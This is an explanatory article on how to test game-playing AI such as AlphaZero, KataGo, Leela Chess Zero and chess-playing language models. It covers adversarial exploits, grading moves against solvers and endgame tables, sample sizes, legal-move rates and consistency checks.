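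Exploitability can also fail to distinguish strong players from weak ones in games like chess. A champion with one obscure losing line and a player that always resigns can both have the worst possible score, because a perfect opponent beats each every time. Timbers and colleagues suggest also reporting how much training it took to find the exploit, which would distinguish the two players.

An adversary might win simply because it plays better. Wang and colleagues rule this out by showing that their adversaries lose to amateurs, even though they beat KataGo and KataGo beats human professionals. They also report how much compute the adversary used, since otherwise someone could train KataGo for longer and call the stronger program an attack.

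### Are the new positions simply harder?

Twenty random moves can leave one side a rook down. If this happened often, the opening would decide many games, and the stronger player's win rate would move towards 50% regardless of who was playing. Karvonen's chess model won far fewer games after random openings, so he checked whether unbalanced positions could explain the drop by having different strength levels of Stockfish play each other. The figures below are the stronger level's win rates over 5,000 games per setting, at 0.01 seconds per move, with a 95% margin of error of about one percentage point.

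| Pairing | No random moves | 20 random moves | 40 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 against level 0 | 81.2% | 81.2% | 77.9% |
| Level 15 against level 9 | 65.5% | 72.8% | 67.5% |

The first pairing is closer to the model's own strength. To see how much its result rules out, suppose that a share q of random openings decides the game at once, half of them for each side. The stronger level would then win

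0.812 · (1 − q) + 0.5 · q

of its games. With 20 random moves, the win rate didn't fall at all, and after allowing for the margins of error, q can be at most about 5%. With 40, the drop of 3.3 points implies a q of about 11%. Lopsided openings are therefore a poor explanation for the model's decline. Draws aside, they would also have pulled its score towards 50%, and it ended far below that.

In the second pairing, the stronger level gained seven points with 20 random moves, too much to be chance, and Karvonen was unsure how to explain it. He noted that the stronger level always played White, and moving first may be worth more in a random position. If so, that advantage could also have hidden some of the damage from lopsided openings in the first pairing, and the estimate of q would be too low. Playing every opening twice, with colours reversed, would remove this doubt.

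Stockfish also searches ahead, while Karvonen's model does not, so a board full of undefended pieces may be much harder for the model but no harder for Stockfish. A better comparison would be another player without search that is about as strong on ordinary positions but was trained differently. The tester can also use a deep search to keep only positions that it rates as roughly level and that offer about as many good moves as the familiar ones.

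### How many games or positions a claim needs

The solver-trained Chomp player found a winning move in 29 of the 35 random positions, or 83%. A confidence interval shows how far the true rate could plausibly be from that figure. For a proportion p out of n trials, the Wilson interval is

[ p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Here it comes to 0.796 ± 0.123, or about 67% to 92%. The player may fail in one such position out of three, or in one out of twelve.

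Even so, the drop from its own games is real. Its 793 correct moves came from 60 games, and moves from the same game are not independent, so it is safer to count 60 games without an error. The confidence interval for 60 out of 60 starts at 94%, still above 92%.

A perfect score in a small sample doesn't show that a program almost never loses. ELF OpenGo, another Go program, won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. Wang and colleagues point out that this result is consistent with a true win rate as low as about 83%, because a program with that rate would still win 20 in a row about once in 40 attempts.

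To estimate a rate p to within a margin m, a tester needs about z² · p(1 − p)/m² independent trials. When p is near 83%, that means about 220 positions for a margin of five points and about 5,400 for one point. Detecting the difference between true rates of 80% and 90% four times out of five takes about 200 positions in each group. A small test may miss rare errors entirely. If a player fails in 1% of positions, a tester needs about 300 positions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

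These counts assume that each trial adds new information. Two players with no randomness will repeat the same game from the same start, so 1,000 games between them count as one. Mészáros and colleagues avoided this by starting their tournament games from varied standard openings. The number of training runs also matters, because scores can vary between runs. Kong and colleagues used three random seeds, and scores on the random Chomp positions averaged 81.6%, with a standard deviation of 9.3 points across runs. Grading more positions would measure those three networks more precisely, but it would do little to show what the same training usually produces.

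Luck also inflates any result that the tester selected for being high. Wang and colleagues played 50 games with each of many saved versions of an adversary, enough to show a trend. The version that looks best after 50 games was probably somewhat lucky, so its win rate should be measured on a separate, larger set of games. Wang and colleagues played over 1,000 games with their strongest version.

### Design errors and their signs

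Several common mistakes leave a recognisable pattern in the results.

- Mixing puzzles with ordinary positions. A chess puzzle usually has one clearly best move, which makes agreement with an engine more likely. The sign is a gap that already exists among familiar positions: the network of Mészáros and colleagues matched Stockfish's first choice in 71% of familiar puzzles, against 56% of ordinary positions.
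- Ignoring what chance would score. In shuffled starting positions, only about 12 moves are in practical use, so a random pick among them lands in Stockfish's top ten 83% of the time. The network's 85% to 89% on that measure is barely better, although it looks impressive beside its scores elsewhere.
- Treating whole games as familiar. Pawns promote during ordinary games, and 0.29% of the positions the network faced in standard tournament games were of the kind removed from its training. The sign is a few illegal moves in full games and none in the held-out positions.
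- Accepting wins that depend on the scoring rules. In Go, the adversary of Timbers and colleagues won by getting AlphaZero to pass while doomed stones were still on the board. Human players would have removed those stones and given AlphaZero the win. The sign is that the wins stop when the tester forbids early passing.
- Testing only an altered victim. Wang and colleagues did forbid KataGo to pass early, but in some positions passing is the only safe choice, and one adversary learned to set up exactly those. It lost to the unaltered program.
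- Changing other search settings along with the number of visits. KataGo can run its search on several processor threads at once, but at the same number of visits, more threads tend to weaken it. Wang and colleagues normally used one thread, but needed 1,024 to finish games at ten million visits per move. A victim weakened this way should also do worse against ordinary opponents.

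## Scoring moves against a known correct answer

Romein and Bal solved awari, a board game of sowing seeds into pits, by computing the exact value of every position. They then graded the moves of two champion programs that were thought to play almost perfectly. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) reports that one program chose a correct move only 82% of the time and the other only 87%. Match results had not revealed these errors because no opponent played well enough to punish them.

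A player can blunder several times and still win if the opponent blunders too, so a win rate doesn't measure the quality of individual moves. A tester can grade each move separately with an oracle, which is a solver or endgame table that gives the exact value of every move.

### Four measures of error

Let σ(s,a) be the oracle's value for move a in position s, and let v(s) be the value of the best move there. A move is correct if σ(s,a) = v(s). Otherwise it loses v(s) − σ(s,a).

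Kong and colleagues print a complete 39-move Connect Four game that their plain AlphaZero played against itself, with the solver's assessment of each move. The common measures for that game are as follows.

| Measure | Definition | Result in this game |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle-match rate | Share of graded moves that are among the solver's best | 31 of 39 (79%) |
| Longest correct run | Most correct moves in a row | 17, at the end of the game |
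| First mistake | The earliest move that the solver doesn't rate best | Move 1 |
| Value lost per move | Average of v(s) − σ(s,a), counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1 | 0.15 |

The match rate counts all mistakes equally. Three of the eight mistakes only made a win slower or a loss faster, which this solver also penalizes. The other five changed the result that perfect play would have reached. If a tester counts only those five, AlphaZero played 34 of 39 moves correctly, or 87%.

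The match rate also gives credit for moves that nobody could get wrong. In ten of the 39 positions every legal column was correct, often because few columns were still open. A player choosing at random in the same positions would have matched the solver about 52% of the time. If m is the match rate and c is the rate expected by chance, then

(m − c) / (1 − c)

gives 0 for random play and 1 for perfect play. This game scores 0.58, which is a less flattering figure than 79%. The long correct run at the end has the same weakness, since it began when only four columns were open.

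### Grundy numbers and the easy square boards

Chomp is an impartial game, meaning that both players have the same moves available in any position. Each position in such a game has a Grundy number, which a solver computes by working backwards from the end:

g(s) = mex { g(s′) : s′ is one move from s },

where mex is the smallest whole number, starting from 0, that is missing from the set. A position with Grundy number 0 is lost for the player to move, because none of the positions one move away has the number 0. Any other position is won, and the winning moves are those that reach a 0.

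A 2 × 2 Chomp board is small enough to work out by hand. Each move removes the chosen square and everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the poisoned top-left square loses, so the calculation leaves that move out.

- The poisoned square alone offers no safe move, so its number is 0.
- With one neighbouring square left, the only safe move reaches 0. The smallest missing number is 1.
- With both neighbours left, in an L shape, either bite leaves a position numbered 1. The smallest missing number is 0, so this position is lost.
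- On the full board, biting the diagonal square leaves the L (0), and biting either neighbour leaves two squares (1). The smallest missing number is 2, so the first player wins, by biting the diagonal square.

On larger boards, an L whose arms have a and b squares, not counting the poisoned one, has Grundy number a ⊕ b, where ⊕ means adding in binary without carrying. Equal arms give 0, which is why the mirroring strategy wins on every square board. In one recorded 9 × 9 game, the second player cut an arm from eight squares to seven. The solver computed the position's Grundy number as 8 ⊕ 7 = 15, and AlphaZero returned it to 0 by cutting the other arm to seven.

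Opening with the diagonal square on a 10 × 11 board loses, because it leaves arms of nine and ten squares, and 9 ⊕ 10 = 3, which is not zero. The only winning first bite is the square in the third row and third column, and no simple rule is known for the moves that follow. On a square board, the winning player only has to compare two lengths.

### The 2026 study of Connect Four and Chomp

Kong and colleagues compared three versions of AlphaZero, each trained three times from different random seeds. They graded 60 self-play games per version and board and a small set of positions reached by random legal moves. In Chomp they graded only winning positions, because every move loses in a lost position.

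| Test | Plain AlphaZero | Recent positions added to the input | Trained on solver-labelled moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, own games | 1,700 of 2,165 (78.5%) | Not tested | 1,828 of 2,153 (84.9%) |
| Connect Four, random starts | 33 of 56 (58.9%) | Not tested | 43 of 56 (76.8%) |
| Chomp 9 × 10, own games | 487 of 800 (60.9%) | 272 of 563 (48.3%) | 1,065 of 1,123 (94.8%) |
| Chomp 9 × 10, random starts | 17 of 34 (50.0%) | 6 of 34 (17.6%) | 34 of 34 (100%) |
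| Chomp 10 × 11, own games | 484 of 1,021 (47.4%) | 317 of 685 (46.3%) | 793 of 793 (100%) |
| Chomp 10 × 11, random starts | 14 of 35 (40.0%) | 10 of 35 (28.6%) | 29 of 35 (82.9%) |

In Connect Four, plain AlphaZero made an average of 0.87 correct moves before its first mistake. On both Chomp boards, its first move was wrong in all 60 games. Its moves improved as the board shrank and the search could reach the end of the game.

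Some of the drop in Connect Four from 78.5% to 58.9% may come from the grading rather than from failure on unfamiliar positions. Full games include many late moves where a mistake is impossible, and the random starts may include fewer of them. The 58.9% is also based on only 56 positions, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 46% to 71%.

Each Chomp network also learned from only 7,000 self-play games and each Connect Four network from 14,000, whereas the original AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess. The results are therefore good evidence about these networks but weaker evidence about what AlphaZero's method could achieve with more training.

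### Capacity, training signal and coverage

The two altered versions help diagnose the errors because each changes one possible cause. A network might lack information in its input, or lack the capacity to compute the right answer. Its training might never have pushed it toward that answer, or it might have learned the answer only for the positions it was trained on.

The second version received the three most recent positions instead of one. If missing history had caused the errors, its score should have risen, but it was lower in every Chomp test. This is unsurprising because a single Chomp board contains everything needed to find the right move.

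The third version kept the same network design, search and number of games, but added a term to the training loss:

L = L_policy + L_value + λ · L_aux, with L_aux = −Σ q(a) log p(a).

p is the policy network's probability for each move, q puts nearly all its weight on the moves the solver rates best, and λ sets how much the extra term counts. The solver did not guide the search or choose moves during play. Adding the term raised the match rate on the 10 × 11 board from 47.4% to 100%, so a network of this size can represent what it needs to win from the opening position. A weak training signal is therefore a better explanation than lack of capacity for plain AlphaZero's failure there. A network that learns only from its own search and the results of its own games may never get a clear indication of which bite wins.

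The same network missed six of 35 positions from random starts, which suggests that coverage matters as well. The full games were a narrower test than their 793 moves imply, because every graded move belonged to the first player. That player never made a mistake, so the second player never had a winning position to be graded on.

On the 9 × 10 board, the pattern reversed. The solver-trained version got all 34 random positions right but made 58 mistakes in its own games, and only 34 of the 60 games were error-free. A perfect score on 34 positions is consistent with a true accuracy of about 90%, so the random starts may not have been easier for it. Still, testing only this board would have shown no sign of a coverage problem.

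The comparison also can't show what was wrong inside plain AlphaZero. Training with the solver may have built an encoding of the winning positions that plain AlphaZero lacked, or it may have taught the policy to use information that plain AlphaZero already encoded. Better labels also lead to better self-play games, so the comparison changed both the training signal and the positions the network trained on. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that they have not isolated the weak signal as the cause, and suggest varying the search budget and the network design.

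### Nim and the problem of parity

This line of research began with Nim, a simpler game in which players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The Grundy number of a position is the nim-sum (⊕) of its heap sizes. For heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the Grundy number is 9, and the only winning move is to take the whole heap of nine.

Each binary digit of the nim-sum records whether an odd or even number of heaps have a 1 in that place, which is called parity. Parity is hard for neural networks to learn from examples because partial information is useless. One hidden heap in Nim can make the visible heaps useless for judging who is winning, whereas a chess player who sees three quarters of the board can usually make a reasonable guess about who is ahead.

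Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven heaps. Its Elo rating against its own earlier versions rose on all three boards, although on the largest it levelled off after about 420 rounds of training. The value network's accuracy at telling won positions from lost ones reached 90% with five heaps and just over 60% with six, but stayed near 50% with seven, no better than guessing. The policy network's first choice on seven heaps was hardly better than a random move, even though the program's rating had risen.

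They distinguish a champion, who gets the best possible result from the standard starting position against any opponent, from an expert, who finds the best move in every legal position. Suppose the game starts with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. A champion can memorise the opening move, which leaves an even number of single counters, but an expert has to tell odd from even in any position that might follow.

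Zhou and Riis attribute the failure to parity and report two control experiments on the five-heap board. When they replaced the networks with lookup tables, the policy's accuracy roughly doubled, to about 80%. They also removed parity from the game by changing the rules so that each player owned particular heaps. The program then learned to play well within ten rounds of training.

Parity is a plausible obstacle, but even with the two controls, the experiments don't separate it from everything else that makes Nim hard for self-play. The value table was about as accurate as the value network, yet deciding who is winning requires the nim-sum just as much as choosing a move does. The altered game is far easier in other ways, since the best policy is always to remove one counter.

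Networks can compute the function, but learning it is difficult. Zhou and Riis cite older work in which researchers set a network's weights by hand to solve parity exactly. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) reported a network that scores 100% on Nim without a lookup table.

Riis (2024), in *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks*, proposed giving the network recent positions as well as the current one, which can turn a global calculation into a local one. Suppose a player leaves a nim-sum of 0, and the opponent then reduces one heap from x to y. The nim-sum is now x ⊕ y, which the player can calculate from the changed heap alone and must return to 0. Queen Mary University of London's *NIM*, an online demonstration, reports that a network shown one position stayed near chance, while one shown two could learn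 to restore the nim-sum in this way.

The shortcut works only if the previous position had a nim-sum of 0. A player that starts from an arbitrary position, or has already made a mistake, still has to compute the nim-sum of all the heaps. Extra history could therefore produce a champion that is not an expert. Kong and colleagues tried the idea in Chomp and suggest that it failed because a bite removes a two-dimensional block, which leaves no single change to undo.

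### Chess endgames and later tests

Chess has no solver for the full game, but endgame tables give the exact result of every position with up to seven pieces. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used them to grade Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Their test covered nine types of endgame with three or four pieces, and included every position where the choice of move could change the result. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so moves that won slowly were still correct.

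The policy network of an early, weak version made mistakes in 10.0% of about 20.7 million positions. A well-trained version made mistakes in 0.23%, and the same version with 400 simulations per move made them in 0.0035%, or about one position in 29,000. Learned players can come very close to perfect play in some parts of a game.

Haque and colleagues sorted queen-against-rook positions by the number of moves needed to force the win (or, in drawn positions, by the length of the slowest loss that a mistake could lead to). The network still erred, and did so more often at lengths that few positions shared. This fits the coverage argument, but they counted positions in the endgame table rather than in Leela's training games, and rarer kinds of position may also be harder.

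Search didn't always help at first. In one pawn endgame, the policy network ranked the winning move first, but the value network overrated a drawing move, and the program chose the drawing move with up to 1,600 simulations. It settled on the winning move only after about 2,700. A tester should therefore grade the policy network's first choice and the program's final move separately, because the program can play a wrong move even when the policy network ranks the right one first.

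*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) later extended the method by comparing the two engines without search in endgames of three to five pieces. Leela made mistakes in 1.32% of won positions and 1.07% of drawn ones, compared with 1.47% and 1.67% for Stockfish. Leela's error rate was above 3% when White had a bishop and knight against a lone pawn, so the near-perfect results with fewer pieces do not carry over to every endgame.

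Husna and Müller tested KataGo on Go endgames that an exact solver can handle. On 22 published puzzles, its strong network with 100 visits found a winning move 74% of the time. On positions taken from perfectly played games, it succeeded 98% of the time, partly because many of those positions had four to ten winning moves. When KataGo played matches against the solver from similar positions, it kept the win in 90.8% of them. More search did not reliably help. In one puzzle, KataGo chose a winning move with a small search but switched to a losing one as the search grew, and it rated winning and losing moves about equally throughout.

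### When there is no oracle

In most positions of chess and Go nobody knows the correct move, so testers score moves with a strong engine, which can itself be badly wrong. In *Chess AI* (2021), Leela examined 60 million positions of a composed puzzle without finding a forced checkmate, and gave its preferred move a 5.9% chance of winning. Zhou and Riis describe a position from one of Leela's games where it examined a million positions and missed a checkmate in five moves that a conventional search would find almost instantly.

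A judge that uses the same network as the player will also share its errors. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) used Leela as a player and a separate copy with the same settings to estimate how much winning chance each move lost. This is reasonable for comparing a weaker partner's moves with Leela's own, but it would be useless for finding positions that Leela misjudges. To find those, the judge should have a different design and search much more deeply than the player. The tester can also check the judge against endgame tables, and rerun it with an even deeper search on a sample of positions to see how often its scores change.

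The simplest score, agreement with the engine's first choice, underrates a player when several moves are equally good. Suppose half the test positions have one best move and half have four, and a perfect player picks among equal moves at random. It agrees with the engine in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 62.5% of positions. If the share with four best moves rises to 80% in a set of unusual positions, the player's agreement falls to 40%, though it still plays perfectly. Accepting every equally good move removes that penalty but raises the score a random player would get, so the tester also needs to report that score.

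Scoring a move by the value it loses avoids having to choose one correct move. Chess engines usually express this loss in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The average can depend on a few very large losses. Sadmine and colleagues found an average loss of 282 centipawns, with a standard deviation of 1,476, in positions where Stockfish's network erred and Leela's did not. Losing a pawn's worth of advantage also matters little to a player who is already a queen ahead. It is usually more informative to convert the engine's evaluation to a winning chance and count the moves that reduce it by more than, say, ten percentage points.

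Comparing moves with a known correct answer can show that they were bad, but not why the program chose them. In a five-heap Nim position that Zhou and Riis examined, with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the policy network put 97.4% of its probability on a losing move. The value network correctly rated that move as lost, at −0.99, but the policy network gave the one winning move so little probability that the search tried it only once in 65,536 simulations. At the start of the seven-heap game, by contrast, the policy was nearly uniform and the value network rated every move close to 0, so neither output separated the three winning moves from the rest.

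Scoring against an oracle would count both cases the same way, as failures to find the winning move. The five-heap network got at least one relevant fact right, while the seven-heap network's outputs gave no evidence that it had identified the winning player. That network might still have encoded every heap correctly and failed only to combine them.

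## Checking whether the player still obeys the rules and treats equal positions alike

A player that makes legal but poor moves in a strange position probably still represents the position correctly. To move a bishop legally, a network must represent where the bishop stands, which squares on its diagonals are empty and whether the move would expose its own king. A burst of illegal moves suggests that the network represents some of these facts incorrectly. The test is easy to run because ordinary software can check whether a move is legal, without a solver or a strong engine. It only works if nothing filters out illegal moves before the program chooses.

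Mészáros and colleagues define rule extrapolation as the ability to keep making legal moves in positions unlike those in training, and strategy adaptation as the ability to keep finding good moves in those positions.

### A chess network outside its training

The network has 270 million weights. It reads the board as a line of FEN text and imitates the moves that Stockfish rated best. It can output any of 1,968 moves, of which about 30 are legal in a typical position, so random output would be legal less than 2% of the time. Its filtered training data contained no positions in which one side had extra pieces of one type or two bishops on the same colour. Each row below covers about 1,000 positions.

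| Positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary held-out positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Unusual puzzles | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
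| Boards full of knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The network seems to play weakly while still representing the position correctly, because its legal-move rate stays high as its agreement with Stockfish collapses. But much of that collapse may occur only because some sets offer more good moves, which lowers agreement even if the play is no worse. On the boards full of knights and rooks, White has roughly 60 to 70 legal moves, so a player choosing among them at random would match Stockfish's first choice about 1.5% of the time and land in its top ten about 15% of the time. The network's agreement there is no better than chance, but its legal-move rate is far above the chance rate of about 3%.

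The puzzles make the fairest comparison, because both the familiar and the unusual ones have one clearly best move. Agreement was only 2.8 percentage points lower on the unusual puzzles, and the network solved 54.7% of them from start to finish, compared with 58.8% of the familiar ones. With 1,000 puzzles in each set, either drop could be chance, so the network coped well with these unusual positions.

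All four illegal moves in the unusual puzzles moved a pinned piece. A pin depends on how several pieces line up, so a network can represent every square correctly and still miss it. In one of the four positions, the illegal queen move would have been checkmate if the queen had been free to move. The network may have missed the pin, or it may have encoded the pin and still given the mating move the highest probability. Distinguishing these explanations requires examining its internal activity. Mészáros and colleagues counted 342 cases with a pinned piece on the board, but the four errors may understate how often the network misses pins. In many of those cases, the best move probably didn't involve the pinned piece, so the network could have ignored the pin without making an error.

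Another apparent failure comes from information missing from the input. A chess game can end in a draw when the same position occurs three times, and the network often lets this happen because its input, a FEN line, doesn't list earlier positions. It drew 41% of its fast standard games on Lichess but only 5% of its games against Stockfish, which can detect repetitions. Even a perfect encoding of the input would lack this history, so these draws aren't evidence of a broken internal representation.

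### Whole games of Chess960 and Horde

Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play whole games of standard chess, Chess960 (which shuffles the back-rank pieces) and Horde (which gives White 36 pawns and no king).

| | Standard | Chess960 | Horde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | 99.92% | 99.36% | 95.96% |
| Score against five weak engine levels | 61% | 36% | 15% |
| Lichess rating | 1550 | 1571 | 1178 |

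The legal-move rates are per move, so small differences add up over a game. If errors were independent, about 3% of standard games would contain an illegal move by the network within its first 40 moves, compared with 23% in Chess960 and 81% in Horde.

In Chess960, the network's tournament score fell sharply, but its Lichess rating did not. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also rely on memorised openings and patterns, so they lose strength in Chess960 much as the network does, while Stockfish searches equally well in both games. This is plausible, but the network's Lichess opponents also differed greatly between the two games. Their average rating was 1572 in standard chess and 2041 in Chess960, and humans played 14% of the standard games but 57% of the Chess960 games.

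The Chess960 rating is also hard to reconcile with the results. The network scored 30%, counting draws as half. Under the Elo formula, that score implies a rating of roughly 1890, about 150 points below its opponents. The reported rating could differ from this estimate if the opponents' ratings were widely spread, or if 100 games were too few for the rating to settle. The tournament is better evidence because the network faced the same engine levels in both variants. Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 games, so opening blunders don't explain the lower score.

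In Horde, the network won 31 of 250 games as White. The paper's table of results implies that it won 45 as Black. The paper's text lists 76 wins as Black, but that is the total for both colours. The network may have done poorly as Black partly because it had the wrong goal, since White has no king to checkmate.

### Sorting illegal moves by cause

An illegal move is more informative if the tester can find out which fact the network got wrong. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2022), Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues did this with networks that read only a list of moves, each written as a starting square and an ending square. The tester enters the game so far and a starting square, such as f1, where White has a bishop, and the network supplies the ending square. If it answers g1, it may have mistaken the bishop for another piece, since bishops don't move sideways.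 If it answers g2, where White has a pawn, it may have missed the pawn.

They also trained a version in which a letter for the type of piece sometimes came before a move. The tester can then enter N, for knight, and see which square the network gives for one. After training on 200,000 games, this version gave the square of a suitable piece in 99.6% of trials, even when the real game continued with a different type of piece. When the tester instead gave it the square of a piece that the real game didn't move next, it chose a legal ending square in 93.1% of trials. It therefore rarely lost track of the pieces, and most of its errors came from working out where they could go. A version trained on 15,000 games did worse on both tests, scoring 89.3% and 80.4%.

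The networks were much worse at listing every legal move than at choosing one. If a piece had five legal ending squares, for example, Toshniwal and colleagues checked how many of the network's five most probable squares were legal. On average, about 86% were. They expected this because people rarely play pointless moves and the networks had learned to predict what people play. A network can therefore give a legal move a very low probability because the move is bad, even if it represents the board correctly.

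### Illegal moves by general language models

General language models can also fail to write a readable move. *ChessArena* (2025) counted unreadable answers separately from illegal moves, and tested some models both with and without a list of the legal moves. The last column below gives the share of readable moves that were illegal.

| Model | Legal moves listed? | Unreadable answers | Illegal moves | Illegal share of readable moves |
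|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | No | 51.1% | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | No | 16.9% | 8.7% | 10.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | Yes | 2.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Chess | No | 0% | 30.7% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Chess | Yes | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

OpenAI's o3 produced a legal move in only 47.3% of its answers, compared with 69.3% for Qwen3-8B-Chess without a list of legal moves. But o3's readable moves were almost always legal. Most of its failures were answers with no readable move, which aren't evidence about how it represented the board. Giving a model this list almost eliminates illegal moves, but it also makes legality useless as a test, because the model can copy a move from the list.

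*LLM CHESS* (2025) tested 44 models against an opponent that moved at random. Models that reason at length before answering made instruction-following errors in 24.4% of games and won 45.4% of games on average. Other models made such errors in 71.9% of games and won 0.7% on average. These errors include more than illegal moves, so the gap in error rates may partly reflect better compliance with the required format.

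The newest measurements come from Pleiss and colleagues, who asked each model for a move in standard chess notation and counted unreadable answers as illegal. Such answers made up 14.4% of Claude Opus's total, 0.67% of GPT-5's with minimal reasoning and 0.07% of GPT-5's with moderate reasoning. Their software also rejects ambiguous moves, such as one that two knights could make, so a legal move that is badly written can count as illegal. To guard against this, they also scored the same answers in a second notation, which gives the starting and ending squares. The models in all three studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to newer ones.

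### Why legal moves are not enough

A network can make legal moves without encoding the board at all. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a version of Connect Four in which play continues until the board is full. On a board with 1,000 rows, a program that picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns rarely fill up before the end of the game.

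"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" (Vafa et al., 2024) proposes testing whether a network treats sequences of moves that lead to the same position alike, and sequences that lead to different positions differently. The tests rest on the Myhill-Nerode theorem, which implies that for any two truly different positions in a game with finitely many positions, some sequence of moves is legal from one but not the other. The difference may appear only after many moves, so checking the next move alone can miss it.

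The compression test takes two move sequences that reach the same position. The network generates 30 continuations of the first sequence, and the tester checks whether it also accepts them after the second. The network accepts a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above a threshold, which Vafa and colleagues set at 1%. The pair passes only if the network accepts all 30.

The distinction test uses sequences that reach different positions, q₁ and q₂. Let B be the set of shortest continuations that are legal from q₁ but not from q₂, and let D be the set of continuations that the network accepts after s₁ but not after s₂. Then

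recall = |B ∩ D| / |B|,

which is the share of real differences that the network reproduces. Precision is the share of the network's own shortest distinguishing continuations that reflect a real difference. The random Connect Four player has a recall of 0, since it accepts the same moves everywhere.

The result of the compression test can depend heavily on how far ahead the test looks. One network learned to predict random routes through Manhattan, where intersections take the place of board positions. It passed every time when the test compared only the next step, but only half the time when the test compared longer continuations.

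They also tested two Othello networks from earlier work, one trained on championship games and the other on computer-generated games. Both did well on the usual tests, which check a network's next move and whether the board can be read from its internal activity.

| Test | Championship games | Computer-generated games |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.65 | 0.99 |
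| Distinction, recall | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Fully legal games, no replaced moves | 100% | 100% |
| Fully legal games, 1% of moves replaced | 66% | 99% |
| Fully legal games, 10% of moves replaced | 5% | 97% |

The compression score of zero may overstate the failure. If 10% of a network's continuations fell below the threshold after the other sequence, it would fail 96% of pairs (1 − 0.9³⁰). A network trained on championship games may also accurately give weak legal moves less than 1% probability, since strong players rarely choose them. The test would count this as predicting that the moves are illegal, and small changes in probability could push a move across the threshold.

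The move-replacement test is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on a threshold. Vafa and colleagues replaced some of the network's moves with random legal ones and checked whether the rest of the game stayed legal. An Othello game has about 60 moves, so replacing 1% of them changes at least one move in roughly 45% of games. The championship network failed in 34% of all games, so one or two unexpected moves were usually enough to make it play illegally. Without replacements, it made no illegal moves because it stayed in the kinds of games it had learned.

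### Later tests of move-list networks

Balogh and Jelasity criticise the threshold as arbitrary and search for legal move sequences that lead a network to choose an illegal move. They tested a chess network that was trained on 16 million human games from Lichess and chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on held-out games. Their strongest opponent forced an illegal move in about 39% of games from familiar openings and 86% after 60 random opening moves. An opponent that chose random legal moves got an illegal reply in 11% of games after familiar openings and 50% after random ones.

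The results fit a failure to rebuild the board from the moves. But one missed pin can also end a game, and a per-game success rate counts that the same as a badly scrambled board. Balogh and Jelasity also found that many networks suddenly became unreliable once games passed 150 moves, the length of the longest training games. A correct and complete encoding of the current board would not depend on how many moves had been played.

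Other papers disagree about how much of the board these networks recover. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples. They conclude that the models learn the board's layout. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) found that when a board recovered from an Othello model was wrong, it often still allowed the same next moves as the true board. In those cases the model had recovered enough to play legally but not necessarily to play well, since a good move can depend on discs that don't affect which moves are legal.

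### Consistency checks for players that see the board

A program such as Leela Chess Zero follows the exact rules, so it never makes an illegal move. A tester can still check whether its evaluations are consistent. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) describes several pairs of chess positions that should have the same value. If Leela gives the two positions in a pair very different values, at least one value must be wrong, and the tester doesn't need to know which.

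Rotating or reflecting a chess position without pawns or castling gives an equivalent position. Swapping the setups of White and Black does the same for any position. If a player has only one legal move, making it can't change the result of perfect play. A program's evaluation should also stay about the same after the move it recommends, because the evaluation is supposed to assume best play. The test gave Leela 400 simulations per position and measured the difference between its evaluations of the paired positions, on a scale from −1 to +1.

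| Check | Positions | Difference above 0.25 | Difference above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the recommended move | 400,000 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 400,000 | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

Large failures were rare but sometimes decisive. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, which allowed White to force checkmate, Leela rated Black's chance at 0%.

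Differences in evaluation can have different causes depending on the check. After a recommended or forced move, the search starts one move further on and may find a refutation that was previously out of reach. The difference may therefore come from limited search, even if the network has encoded the position as well as it could. Rotating the board doesn't bring the refutation any closer, so a large difference after rotation is better evidence that the network evaluates equivalent positions differently. However, the rotated boards were artificial, with no pawns and four pieces a side besides the kings, which may explain why the program did worst on them. Programs modelled on AlphaZero turn the board to face the player to move, so the network probably received almost the same input when the sides were swapped. The low rate of differences on that check is therefore only limited evidence that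 the network treats equal positions alike.

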